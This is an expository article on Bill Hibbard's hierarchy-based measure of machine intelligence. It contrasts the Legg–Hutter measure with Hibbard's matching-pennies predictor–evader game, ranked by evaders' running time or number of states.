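# Hibbard's measure of intelligence by hierarchies of environments

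## The Legg–Hutter measure and the prediction game Hibbard used instead

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a mathematical measure of machine intelligence. A program plays a prediction game, and its score is the rank of the hardest set of opponents whose moves it can learn to predict. Hibbard defined two versions of the measure. One treats the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and ranks opponents by how long they may compute. The other treats them as finite-state machines, whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states, and ranks opponents by how many states they have.

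Hibbard offered both as alternatives to a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a few years earlier, and much of his design makes sense only as a response to theirs.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began with the informal idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but each environment has its own rule for assigning rewards, so the format fits chess as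 well as coin-guessing.

Legg and Hutter admitted every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, random behaviour included, so long as the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, which rules out a plain average. Some environments have to count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter let the simple ones count for more. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(μ) for an environment μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen universal Turing machine, that is, a Turing machine able to run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the score of an agent π is

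Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all admitted environments and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The result lies between 0 and 1. No program can compute K in general, so this is a definition of intelligence and not a test that anyone could run as it stands, which Legg and Hutter accepted.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they already treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For that preference to improve an agent's results on average, simple environments must carry more weight than complex ones.

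Legg and Hutter said explicitly that they weight environments by complexity, not difficulty. An environment can have a very long program and still be trivial, for instance if it pays full reward whatever the agent does. More important for Hibbard's argument, a short program can be hard to predict. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it cannot predict at all. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess. This program needs only a few instructions beyond the predictor itself, so if the predictor is short, the program that defeats it is almost as short. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, held that an environment of low complexity will always look simple. That is plausible for programs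 of a few bits, but Legg's construction suggests it fails for programs not much longer. The sequence is hard to predict because its program runs the whole predictor before every output, and program length does not measure that computation.

### Hibbard's two objections

Hibbard's first complaint was that easy environments dominate the score. An environment of complexity 10 weighs 2^20 times, or about a million times, as much as one of complexity 30. There may be many more environments of complexity 30, but that doesn't stop the easy ones from dominating, because all the weights together add up to at most 1. However small an amount one picks, all but finitely many environments together contribute less than that. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made the same criticism and estimated that the sixteen or so environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight. *Turing Tests with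 Turing Machines*, a later paper by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues including Hibbard, puts more than 99% on environments of size below 8. Both figures assume a machine that gives half the weight to complexity 1, a quarter to complexity 2 and so on. Another machine would give different figures, but the total weight of the environments above a given complexity would still shrink toward zero as that complexity increased.

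Hibbard had an answer to the appeal to Occam's razor as well. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) he argued that short programs deserve more weight when they are answers, as when an agent looks for a program that explains what it has seen. In the Legg–Hutter measure the programs are the questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. (He kept this in the paper although, as he noted there, its reviewers had discouraged it.)

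The other complaint was that the Legg–Hutter measure counts reward from the first step, before the agent can find out what sort of environment it is in, whereas we let people learn a task before we judge them on it. The cap on total reward makes this worse. In one environment that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if it has just switched between the actions "up" and "down". An agent that needs ten cycles to notice this can collect at most 1/1024 afterwards. An environment could delay its reward, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out that this generally takes a longer program, which gets less weight in the measure.

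This objection is less clear-cut than the one about easy environments. Hibbard (2008), in an extended version of *Distribution of Environments*, conceded that speed of learning is part of intelligence and that counting from the first step favours quick learners. Before they impose the cap, Legg and Hutter give an example with two agents. One soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other spends 80 cycles exploring, at 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. Which agent counts as more intelligent depends on how long they are compared, and in 2011 Hibbard chose to judge agents over the long run.

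### Trouble with changing the weights

In his 2009 paper, Hibbard had already looked into an obvious repair, keeping the sum and choosing better weights, and the results were discouraging.

The weights depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. Legg and Hutter knew that this could alter how agents rank against each other. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if one sticks to simple machines. Hibbard proved how bad it can get if nobody restricts the choice. Pick any environment, say tic-tac-toe, and build a universal machine as follows:

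- The one-bit program "1" produces tic-tac-toe.
- A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 never halts.
- A program that starts with n+1 zeros ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would.

Tic-tac-toe now has complexity 1 and weight one half. Every other environment needs at least n+1 extra bits, so with n = 10 all of them together weigh less than a thousandth. Every agent's score is therefore half its tic-tac-toe result plus less than 0.001. The machine is contrived, but it is a valid universal machine, and the formula doesn't exclude it. Hutter, who co-invented the measure, later went further. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

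Equal weights fail for a different reason. Hibbard took environments that are finite-state machines, gave machines of the same size the same weight and the same weighting of rewards over time, and required that no machine ever revisit a state. Every agent, however capable, then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is one half if the rewards are 0 and 1.

Hibbard's proof, given in full in the extended version, pairs machines that are identical except for the reward they give for one action in one state. Neither machine has visited that state before, so the agent can't tell them apart and behaves the same way in both until the reward arrives. Every machine has such a partner for each other possible reward. Across all the machines, each reward therefore occurs equally often at every step, whatever the agent does. Hibbard called this a No Free Lunch result, after David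 Wolpert and William Macready's theorem that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite environments. He did not think the ban on repeated states far-fetched, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the physical universe never repeats a state either.

He concluded from this that a useful measure must favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future, and that weighting by program length does this. This concedes a point to Legg and Hutter, and is slightly at odds with his remark about questions and answers in the same paper. He also saw that weights over infinitely many environments must shrink towards zero if their sum is finite, so no choice of weights can keep the hard environments important. One solution he considered was to use only environments within a finite range of sizes, with a lower limit to exclude trivial ones. Hernández-Orallo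 and Dowe replied that nobody knows where to set the lower limit, and that one cannot measure weak agents without simple environments.

They also use a finite set of environments, but choose it differently. In the simplest version of their test, they draw a sample of environments without repeats, with simple environments more likely to be drawn. They then average the agent's results with equal weights, so a hard environment counts as much as an easy one. Their complexity measure adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the program length, which makes it computable. They also discard environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its reward, and in later versions they keep only those in which random play gets an average reward of zero.

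Hibbard granted that this addresses the dominance of easy environments, but objected that a finite set cannot separate agents above some level, since any two agents that get the best possible result in every environment in the sample tie, however much they differ elsewhere. This is right about a fixed sample but less fair to the adaptive test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in the same paper. That test starts at complexity 1 with a microsecond per environment. The complexity rises after good rewards and falls after bad ones, and the time allowed grows by half after each environment. A perfect reward multiplies the complexity by 1.5, so ten in a row take it from 1 to about 58, and there is no fixed ceiling. Hibbard's objection still holds for a test of given length, because any actual run stops somewhere and the final score is an average reward that cannot exceed 1.

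### The game

In 2011 Hibbard dropped the weighted sum but kept the framework of agents and environments. He used a single game, which he had defined in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008). Game theorists call it matching pennies. The agent plays the predictor and the environment plays the evader. In each round both choose a bit at the same time, then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Both players are deterministic programs that choose each bit based on everything the other has played so far. In reinforcement-learning terms, the agent's action is its own bit, its observation is the evader's bit, and its reward for a match is 1.

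Suppose the evader opens with 0 and afterwards always plays the opposite of the predictor's last bit. The predictor opens with 1 and then copies the evader's last bit. Once it has lost twice, it switches to playing the opposite of its own last bit.

| Round | Evader | Predictor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Evader |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Predictor |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Evader |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Predictor |
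| 5 | 0 | 0 | Predictor |

By round 4 the predictor has found the evader's rule, and it wins every round from then on. Hibbard says that a predictor *learns to predict* an evader if there is some finite number k such that the predictor wins every round after round k, and here k is 3.

The definition puts no limit on k, which addresses the complaint about learning time. A predictor may lose the first million rounds and still pass, but from some round on it must win every time. A predictor that goes on missing one round in a thousand forever fails against that evader, just as one that loses every round does. Hibbard suggested a possible variation in which predictors pass by winning some fixed proportion of rounds, above one half and below 1. The definition also ignores how quickly the predictor learns, although his finite-state measure includes speed as a second number.

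Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the game tests a single skill, and that it is useless for players with access to truly random bits, who win half the rounds in the long run against any opponent. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, make only a modest claim for the game, comparing its use to rating an agent by its chess results. They give two reasons for preferring prediction to chess. Following Hutter, they say prediction seems closely connected with intelligence in general. The game also has no best player, so a scale built on it has no top. Given any predictor, one can easily construct another that learns every evader the first one learns and at least one more.

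To rank evaders by difficulty, Hibbard used computing power. In 2008 he had proved that a player with enough of it to simulate every opponent within a given limit will eventually win every round against any of them. He also ran matches between simple programs that record their opponent's habits in lookup tables. The tables grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the computing resources and kept them, although more frequent random moves could stabilise the contest. So he sorted evaders into levels by the resources they may use, with each level including all the evaders from the levels below it. A predictor's score is the highest level in which it learns to predict every evader. A predictor that learns to predict every evader in level 7 but fails against one in level 8 scores 7, even if it can predict all the others in level 8.

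## Ranking evaders by running time

Hibbard's running-time measure sorts evaders by how many steps they need to choose a bit. Each level's limit is a function f that can grow, because the history an evader may search gets longer every round. An evader meets the limit if it takes fewer than f(k) steps in round k for all but finitely many k, that is, if f *majorizes* its running time. Hibbard calls the set of these evaders E_f. The exceptions don't matter, because whether a predictor learns to predict an evader doesn't depend on any finite number of rounds either.

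An evader's time in a given round can depend on what the predictor has played, which Hibbard overlooked in his 2011 paper. He counted the steps an evader takes before producing its kth bit, without specifying the predictor. An evader might answer at once as long as the predictor plays zeros, but calculate for hours after the first 1. It would then belong to a given level of the hierarchy against one predictor but not another, so the two predictors would face different tests. Alexander and Hibbard corrected this in 2021 by defining an evader's running time for a round as the longest it takes on any history that could have come before. After two moves there are four possible histories (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the running time for the next round is the longest the evader takes on any of them.

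### From a list of functions to a score

The limits come from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Examples include multiplication, powers, 2^k and towers of exponentials of any fixed height. Such programs always halt, so one can list all the functions by listing the programs. But no program can list every function computed by always-halting programs in general. If g_1, g_2, g_3 and so on were such a list, then g_k(k) + 1 would also be computable but would differ from every function on the list.

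Hibbard built the levels from S.-C. Liu's 1960 list of the primitive recursive functions. He first replaced each function g_i on the list with its running maximum, so that a limit never falls from one round to the next. He then defined f_m(k) as the largest value that any of the first m running maxima has at k. Level m is the set of evaders that meet the limit f_m. Since f_(m+1) is never smaller than f_m, each level contains the one before. A predictor's score is the largest m such that it learns to predict every evader in level m, or 0 if it fails at level 1.

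To leave room for weak predictors, Hibbard suggested putting slow-growing functions first: g_i(k) = i for i up to 100, and then g_i(k) = (i − 100)k for i up to 200. He did not say what should follow, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that 2^k comes next.

| Level | Limit in round k | Limit in round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | max(100, 50k) | 50,000 |
| 151 | max(100, 51k) | 51,000 |
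| 200 | 100k | 100,000 |
| 201 | max(100k, 2^k) | about 10^301 |

Going from level 150 to 151 gives the evaders 2% more time, but going from 200 to 201 changes their time limit from linear to exponential. If k² then came at level 202, every predictor that passed level 201 would automatically gain another point, because 2^k already covers k². The score therefore ranks predictors, but the distance between two scores means little. Rearranging the list can create or break ties, but it cannot reverse the order of two predictors, provided that of any two limits one eventually stays at or above the other, as with lines, powers and exponentials.

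The first hundred points are also easy to score. A Turing machine moves along its tape one cell at a time, so an evader that starts at the oldest move and has fewer than 100 steps never reads past the first hundred moves. Once both sides have played those moves, what the evader reads no longer changes, and it plays the same bit forever. A predictor that repeats the evader's last bit learns every evader of this kind, so it scores at least 100. It scores little more than that, because it wins only every second round against the evader that always plays the opposite of the predictor's last bit. That evader has to move to the end of the tape, which takes about k steps and puts it just above level 100.

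### The predictor that simulates every opponent

The higher levels would be useless if no predictor could pass them. Hibbard's 2008 proof shows how to build one that learns all of E_f, for any computable limit f. This predictor looks for its opponent among all possible programs. When n rounds are over, it chooses its next move as follows:

1. It lists all programs of at most n bits, shorter ones first.
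2. It feeds each program the moves that it has itself made so far, as if that program were the evader, and runs it for at most f(n+1) steps.
3. It discards every program that doesn't finish, and every program whose moves differ anywhere from those of the real evader.
4. It plays the next move of the first program left on the list, or 1 if there is none.

The real evader is also a program of finite length, and from some round on it finishes in time. After that it is on the list in every round, and step 3 never removes it. Only finitely many programs are ahead of it. If one of these is first on the list and gives the wrong move, the record of the game then contains a round in which it differs from the real evader, so step 3 removes it in every later round. Each program ahead of the real evader can therefore cause at most one loss. Some may stay on the list forever, but only if they cause no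 more losses. After finitely many losses, the predictor wins every round.

Suppose the evader repeats 0, 1, 1, and two programs come before its own on the predictor's list. The first always plays 0, and the second alternates between 0 and 1. For simplicity, assume all three programs are on the list from the start. The predictor follows the first program, winning round 1 and losing round 2. It then switches to the second, which fits the first two rounds, but loses round 3 because that program plays 0 and the evader plays 1. From round 4 on, the predictor follows the evader's own program and wins every round.

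Hibbard adapted this theorem from a lemma in Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and so learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Hibbard's evaders can react to the predictor's moves, so his predictor has to feed those moves to the candidate programs. An evader that ignores its opponent produces a fixed sequence, so Hibbard's theorem covers Legg's case.

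An evader can use the same construction, simulating all predictors within a time limit and playing the opposite of what the first surviving candidate would play. Hibbard concluded that the game is an arms race in computing resources. Pseudo-random moves do not give lasting protection, because a program generates them and an opponent with enough computing resources can simulate that program.

### Finite and infinite scores

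The simulating predictor needs far more time than its opponents, but its running time is primitive recursive if f is. Hibbard's 2011 paper proves this using the fact that, in each round, the predictor loops through a known number of programs and runs each for at most a known number of steps. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie had shown in 1967 that programs built from such loops have primitive recursive running times.

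A predictor with primitive recursive running time can therefore reach any finite level. The predictor built for f_m learns every evader in level m, so it scores at least m.

It is also true that every predictor with a primitive recursive running time has a finite score. Let p be such a predictor. As in Legg's construction, an evader can run p and always play the opposite bit. This evader has to work out its own earlier moves as well, so in round k it needs roughly the time that p needs for rounds 1 to k together, plus some overhead. That total is still below some primitive recursive function, which stands somewhere on the list, say in position m. The evader therefore belongs to level m. Since p loses every round against it, p scores less than m. (Hibbard's own proof uses the stronger evader that beats all predictors within a time limit at once.)

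Some predictors pass every level. Let F(k) = f_k(k) + 1. For every m, F is greater than f_m from round m onwards, so E_F contains all the levels. F is computable, so by the 2008 theorem some predictor learns every evader in E_F. That predictor's running time can't be primitive recursive, because then its score would be finite. Hibbard's original definition gave no score for this case, since there is no largest m, and Alexander and Hibbard assign it a score of infinity.

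At that point the measure stops distinguishing between predictors. A predictor built for a limit far above F can learn evaders that the first one cannot, yet both score infinity. Hibbard had criticised the same defect in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's finite test. The ceiling is very high, since for k above 400 even 2^k steps is more than the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe can have performed so far. The 2021 paper raises the ceiling by replacing Liu's list.

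A recent result shows the same limit in ordinary sequence prediction. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructed a computable predictor that, on any sequence of bits, does about as well in the long run as any primitive recursive predictor. It takes a weighted vote among the primitive recursive predictors, adding them one at a time and reducing the weight of those that make mistakes. After N rounds, its expected number of errors exceeds that of any given primitive recursive predictor by at most a fixed number plus a multiple of √N, so the excess per round shrinks to zero. Leshem also proved that no primitive recursive predictor can achieve this, again by constructing a sequence that contradicts its guesses.

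Leshem's guarantee does not give a predictor an infinite score on Hibbard's scale. It allows mistakes to continue forever as long as they become rarer, whereas Hibbard requires them to stop. It also compares predictors on a given sequence, but an evader would have reacted differently to each predictor.

### No program can compute the score

Alexander and Hibbard proved that no program can compute the score of every predictor, or even determine in every case which of two predictors scores higher. Their proof uses the fact that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt (the halting problem).

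A program that could compare any two predictors' scores could solve the halting problem. Let the weak predictor be the one that always plays 1. It loses every round to the evader that always plays 0, so its score is finite. Let the strong predictor be one with a higher score. For any Turing machine M, we can build a third predictor that runs M for n steps after seeing n moves. If M has not halted by then, the third predictor plays 1. Otherwise it plays what the strong predictor would play. If M never halts, the third predictor always plays 1 and has the same score as the weak one. If M halts, the third predictor eventually switches to the strong strategy and scores higher than the weak one. Comparing the third predictor's score with the weak one's would therefore determine whether M halts.

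The paper treats the last step as obvious, but it needs some care because the evader may react to the 1s that the third predictor played before M halted. An evader that has seen those 1s behaves like a different evader that treats the opening moves as 1s whatever they really were. This other evader needs only a fixed number of extra steps, so choosing a strong predictor that also works against somewhat slower evaders is enough.

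Playing matches doesn't solve the problem, since no number of wins shows that a predictor will win all the remaining rounds. A program also can't decide in general whether a given evader keeps within a given time limit. Like the Legg–Hutter measure, the running-time measure defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical way to test it.

### Computing power and cleverness

The predictors in these proofs try every program until one fits, with no insight into patterns. Legg had already remarked that learning in the limit becomes trivial if the time for generating a sequence is limited but the predictor's time is not. An obvious objection to Hibbard's score is that it rewards computing power more than cleverness.

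A predictor needs computing power to score highly, because a limit on its running time also limits its score. But computing power isn't enough, since a predictor that calculates for a year and then plays 1 still loses to the evader that always plays 0.

The more serious problem is that the score doesn't account for wasted computation. In round 50, with the limit for level 150, Hibbard's 2008 predictor runs all programs of up to 49 bits, about 10^15 of them, for up to 2,500 steps each, or nearly 3 × 10^18 steps in total. The predictor in the 2021 proof checks only the first 49 machines on a numbered list against the whole game so far, which takes about three million steps, plus whatever it needs to reconstruct its own past moves. Both predictors score at least 150. The score also doesn't account for how much later the 2021 predictor learns. The 2008 predictor starts running 50-bit programs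 in round 51, while the 2021 predictor reaches its first one after about 10^15 rounds if its list runs from short programs to long ones.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It normalises an agent's expected success at a range of goals in a range of environments by the computing effort spent on each goal. Of two equally successful agents, the one that uses less computing effort is rated higher. Hibbard called this an interesting idea but replied that it is also useful to know what an agent can do regardless of resources. He agreed that computing resources are "one important component" of intelligence.

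Hibbard's reply seems reasonable, because the most direct way of normalising his score would give odd results. The predictor that copies its opponent's last bit needs about 50 steps in round 50 and scores at least 100. Dividing each score by the steps used in that round would put the copying predictor ahead of the faster level-150 predictor by a factor of about 40,000. Goertzel's measure also requires somebody to choose probability distributions over goals and environments, which reintroduces the problem with weights that Hibbard wanted to avoid. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which restates Goertzel's definition, mentions treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against success. That avoids dividing one quantity by another, but it no longer gives a single number. A simpler way to take resources out of the comparison is to give everybody the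 same limit, as was done on a matching-pennies tournament website that Hibbard mentions.

Hibbard ran matches between lookup-table programs to find out whether extra computing power also decides the game between players too limited to simulate every opponent. Both sides normally began with tables of equal size, and a setting allowed the total size to grow so that one side could gain without the other losing. He added occasional random moves so that the matches would not all turn out the same.

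One side usually took everything, partly because the design enlarged the winner's table after every win. The result does suggest that larger tables help, because otherwise the leader would have had no particular advantage in later rounds. The paper gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. Hibbard found it natural that random moves stabilised the contest, because simple tables can't predict a pseudo-random number generator, though a more sophisticated player could. He also suggested that the same instability affects financial markets, warfare and politics, and that it may help explain growing income inequality, but a few matches between table-lookup programs are weak evidence for these claims.

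### The game without time limits

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) studied iterated matching pennies (IMP) with no time limit on either side. They traced the setting to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable. In Brand and Dowe's version, each side chooses a program, possibly at random, and its payoff is essentially the share of rounds it wins in the long run.

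If the programs must always halt, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own. Suppose the evader picks its program at random from an infinite collection. A finite number of those programs must account for 99% of the probability. The copying side can store these programs and follow the first until it makes a mistake, then the second, and so on. It then loses only finitely many rounds with a probability of at least 99%, and a longer list can bring this as close to certainty as it likes. But the evader can do the same to any strategy of the copying side by playing the opposite bits, so in any pair of strategies at least one side would do better to change. Brand and Dowe compare this to a game of naming the highest number. Hibbard's players also always halt, which fits with his finding that each of them has an opponent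 that beats it.

If programs may run forever, the copying side gains a single strategy that beats every evader. In this version, a program plays 1 by halting and accepting, and 0 by rejecting or never halting. The copying side numbers all Turing machines from 0. In each round it runs the machine whose number equals its losses so far and copies its move. If the evader is machine 1,000, the copying side loses at most 1,000 rounds. When the simulated machine never halts, the copying side doesn't halt either, so both play 0. The evader can't use the same method to play the opposite move, because it would have to play 1 whenever the simulated machine runs forever, and no program can recognise every such case.

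Hibbard's predictors cannot use this strategy, because they have to produce a bit in every round. In Brand and Dowe's game, a program may still be running in round 5 when round 6 begins, and scoring round 5 would require knowing that the program will never halt.

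## Ranking evaders by number of states

A Turing machine's tape is infinite, but according to current physics the universe contains only a finite amount of information. Hibbard therefore considered finite-state machines more realistic and defined a second version of his measure for them. He later put the limit at 10^120 bits in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, where he also argued that infinite sets make the theory of AI needlessly complicated.

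The finite-state measure keeps the same game and definition of learning to predict, but it limits the number of states an evader can have instead of its computing time. A device with k bits of memory can be in 2^k different states, so an evader with 1,000 states needs only about ten bits.

### The machines and the two-part score

A finite-state machine works from a table. In each round it looks up its current state and its opponent's last bit, and the table gives the bit to play and the next state. Before round 1 there is no last bit, so each machine starts as if the other had just played 0. If x_n is the evader's bit in round n and y_n the predictor's, the evader's table M works like this:

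(next state, x_(n+1)) = M(y_n, current state), with y_0 = 0

The predictor has a table of the same kind, which takes x_n as input and starts from x_0 = 0.

Level m, written E_m, is the set of all evaders with at most m states. As in the running-time measure, a predictor's score m is the highest level it passes, or 0 if it passes none. Hibbard adds a second number, t, the round after which the predictor makes no more errors against any evader in level m. Such a round exists because the level contains only finitely many different machines. A running-time level contains infinitely many, so such a round may not exist.

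The full score is the pair (m, t), and a higher m or a lower t indicates more intelligence. Hibbard calls the pair a finer measure than m alone, which suggests using t to break ties. The value of t depends on when the last error happens, not on how many errors there are, so one late error counts against a predictor more than a dozen early ones.

### An algorithm that passes any level

For any m, Hibbard constructs a predictor that learns every evader in E_m:

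1. Before the game, it lists all the machines in E_m in some fixed order and sets each to its initial state.
2. In each round, it plays the bit that the first machine on the list would play.
3. When it sees the evader's actual bit, it removes every machine that would have played something else. It moves the others to their next states.
4. If the list is ever empty, it plays 0 from then on.

This works for the same reason as Hibbard's 2008 predictor. The real opponent stays on the list, and each wrong candidate causes at most one loss. The argument is simpler at a finite level, because all the candidates are on the list from the start and none of them can run for too long. The list has finitely many possible contents, so the predictor is a finite-state machine.

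Reversing the output again gives an evader that beats every predictor with at most m states. Every finite-state predictor therefore has a finite score, whereas scores can be infinite under the running-time measure. For every level, there is a finite-state predictor that passes it.

Level 1 has only four evaders, because a machine with one state can only react to the predictor's last bit. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's last bit and one reverses it. Suppose the algorithm lists them in that order and plays against the reverser.

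| Round | Evader | Predictor | Machine followed | Machines left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Always 0 | Always 1, reverser |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Always 1 | Always 1, reverser |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Always 1 | Reverser |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Reverser | Reverser |

The predictor wins every round from round 4 on. It loses only round 1 against the evader that always plays 1, and it never loses against the other two. Its last error at level 1 is therefore in round 3.

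The predictor fails at level 2, which includes an evader that plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After round 1 the list contains "always 0" and the copier. Both would play 0 in round 2, but the evader plays 1, which empties the list. The predictor then plays 0 forever and loses every second round. Its score is (1, 3).

The 3 depends on the order of the list. With "always 1" at the top, the predictor opens with 1, and its score improves to (1, 2). After an opening 0, "always 1" and the reverser both play 1 in round 2, so the predictor can't tell them apart until round 3. An opening 1 makes them differ a round earlier. No predictor can do better than 2 at this level, but at higher levels the best order is much harder to find.

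### One failure sets the score

The predictor that repeats the evader's last bit beats three of the four evaders in level 1. It wins only every second round against the reverser, so its score is 0. A predictor that always plays 0 also scores 0, although it beats only two of the four evaders and loses every round to the other two.

A predictor that repeats the last bit scores at least 100 in the running-time measure, because the reverser needs too much time to belong to the first 100 levels. As a finite-state machine, the reverser needs only one state. The two measures therefore rank the difficulty of opponents differently, and a predictor's score can depend heavily on which measure is used.

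An advantage of the all-or-nothing rule is that nobody has to decide how much each evader should count. Any partial credit within a level would require that decision. Giving each table equal weight would count simple behaviour many times over, because nearly half of the 256 two-state tables play exactly like one of the four one-state evaders.

Hibbard suggests a variation in which a predictor only has to win a fixed share of rounds, greater than one half. This would help a predictor that keeps making occasional errors, but not the one that repeats the last bit, which wins exactly half its rounds against the reverser. A predictor would still have to reach the required share against every evader in the level.

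Information theorists have used a graded score for a related problem. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024) describes work on predicting a fixed sequence of bits with finite-state machines, scored by their long-run share of errors. The lowest share that any finite-state predictor can achieve measures how predictable the sequence is, and a single universal method reaches that share in the long run. This method predicts the likelier bit when the evidence clearly favours one, and chooses at random when the evidence is nearly even. Because the sequence is fixed, it can't react to the predictor as an opponent such as the reverser does.

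### Random evaders and larger alphabets

The measure would not work if evaders could make random choices. An evader that tosses a fair coin needs only one state, but no predictor can win more than half the rounds against it in the long run. If level 1 included this evader, every predictor would score 0, even under the milder rule. Pseudo-random evaders don't cause this problem. For example, a generator with 20 bits of memory has at most about a million states, so it belongs to some level.

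In his later work on finite agents, Hibbard modelled environments as finite programs that can make random choices. Those agents choose the action with the highest expected value. They don't have to be right in every round, so the definition still works when the environment is unpredictable.

The players also have only two symbols to choose from. Hibbard thought it might be possible to define similar hierarchies with more actions and observations. The elimination algorithm would work unchanged, but the milder rule would need a different minimum, because with ten symbols random guessing wins only a tenth of the rounds.

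### How large a predictor has to be

A predictor with s states loses every round to some evader with at most 2s states. The predictor's next move depends on its state and the evader's last bit, which together have 2s combinations. The evader can use these combinations as its own states. For each one, the predictor's table gives the predictor's next bit and next state, and the evader plays the opposite bit. That bit and the predictor's next state make up the next combination, so the evader doesn't need the predictor's bits as input and produces a fixed sequence. Since this evader is in level 2s, the predictor's score m must be less than 2s.

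The predictor that repeats the evader's last bit has one state. The two-state evader that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on beats it every round, because the evader always plays the opposite of the bit the predictor repeats.

This limit is far too high for larger predictors. An evader with m states can repeat any string of m bits forever, and there are 2^m such strings. Suppose a predictor with s states learns all these evaders, so that it eventually stops making errors against any of them. From then on, the evader's bits always match the predictor's, so at the start of a repetition, the predictor's state and the evader's last bit determine every later prediction. Different strings require different predictions, so each string needs its own combination of state and last bit. There are only 2s combinations, so s must be at least 2^(m−1).

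A predictor with k bits of memory therefore scores at most k + 1. This limits a predictor with a million states to a score of 20, whereas the 2s argument gives a limit of nearly two million.

The argument is adapted from *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020), which studies the same game with the same requirement to win all but finitely many rounds. It proves that beating every n-state machine takes about 2^n states, and that 2^n times some polynomial in n is enough. That many states are enough because a predictor doesn't need its opponent's whole table. Once the opponent has stopped winning, how it would react to a win doesn't matter, so its moves form a sequence of bits that eventually repeats. For n = 5 there are at most 320 such sequences, compared with about 1.6 billion complete machines.

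Makarov's predictor tries these patterns one after another, moving to the next whenever it loses. It doesn't track the opponent's state, so it may try the right pattern at the wrong moment. For this reason, it contains many copies of each pattern. Makarov proved that arranging the copies in random order has a positive chance of producing a predictor that beats every opponent. A suitable order therefore exists, although the proof doesn't identify it.

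In Makarov's machines, the state alone determines the output bit. Rewriting one of Hibbard's machines in this form can double its number of states, so Makarov's result guarantees a predictor for level m with about 4^m states, times a polynomial factor. The best predictors with k bits of memory therefore score between roughly k/2 and k + 1. More memory doesn't guarantee a higher score, since a predictor with a billion states can still play 0 forever, but for the best predictors at each size, the score is essentially a measure of memory.

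### Games between finite automata

Game theorists had studied such contests since the 1980s, measuring a strategy's complexity by its number of states. Their players usually choose a deterministic machine at random before the game. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how much larger one side's machines must be to benefit from the other side's limits. In matching pennies, a less than exponential advantage gains nothing in the limit. For example, if the evader may use n states and the predictor n² or even n^100, the share of rounds the predictor can secure still approaches one half as n grows.

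In the proof, the weaker side repeats a random string. Suppose an evader repeats 1,000 random bits. From any given starting state, the predictor has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of matching at least 600 of them. Even if it has a million states, the chance that any of them would do this well is below 1 in 400. The number of states the predictor needs for a good chance of matching at least 60% of the bits grows exponentially with the string's length.

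Predictors also need exponentially many states under Hibbard's milder rule, because a predictor that wins 60% of rounds against every evader would also win 60% against one chosen at random.

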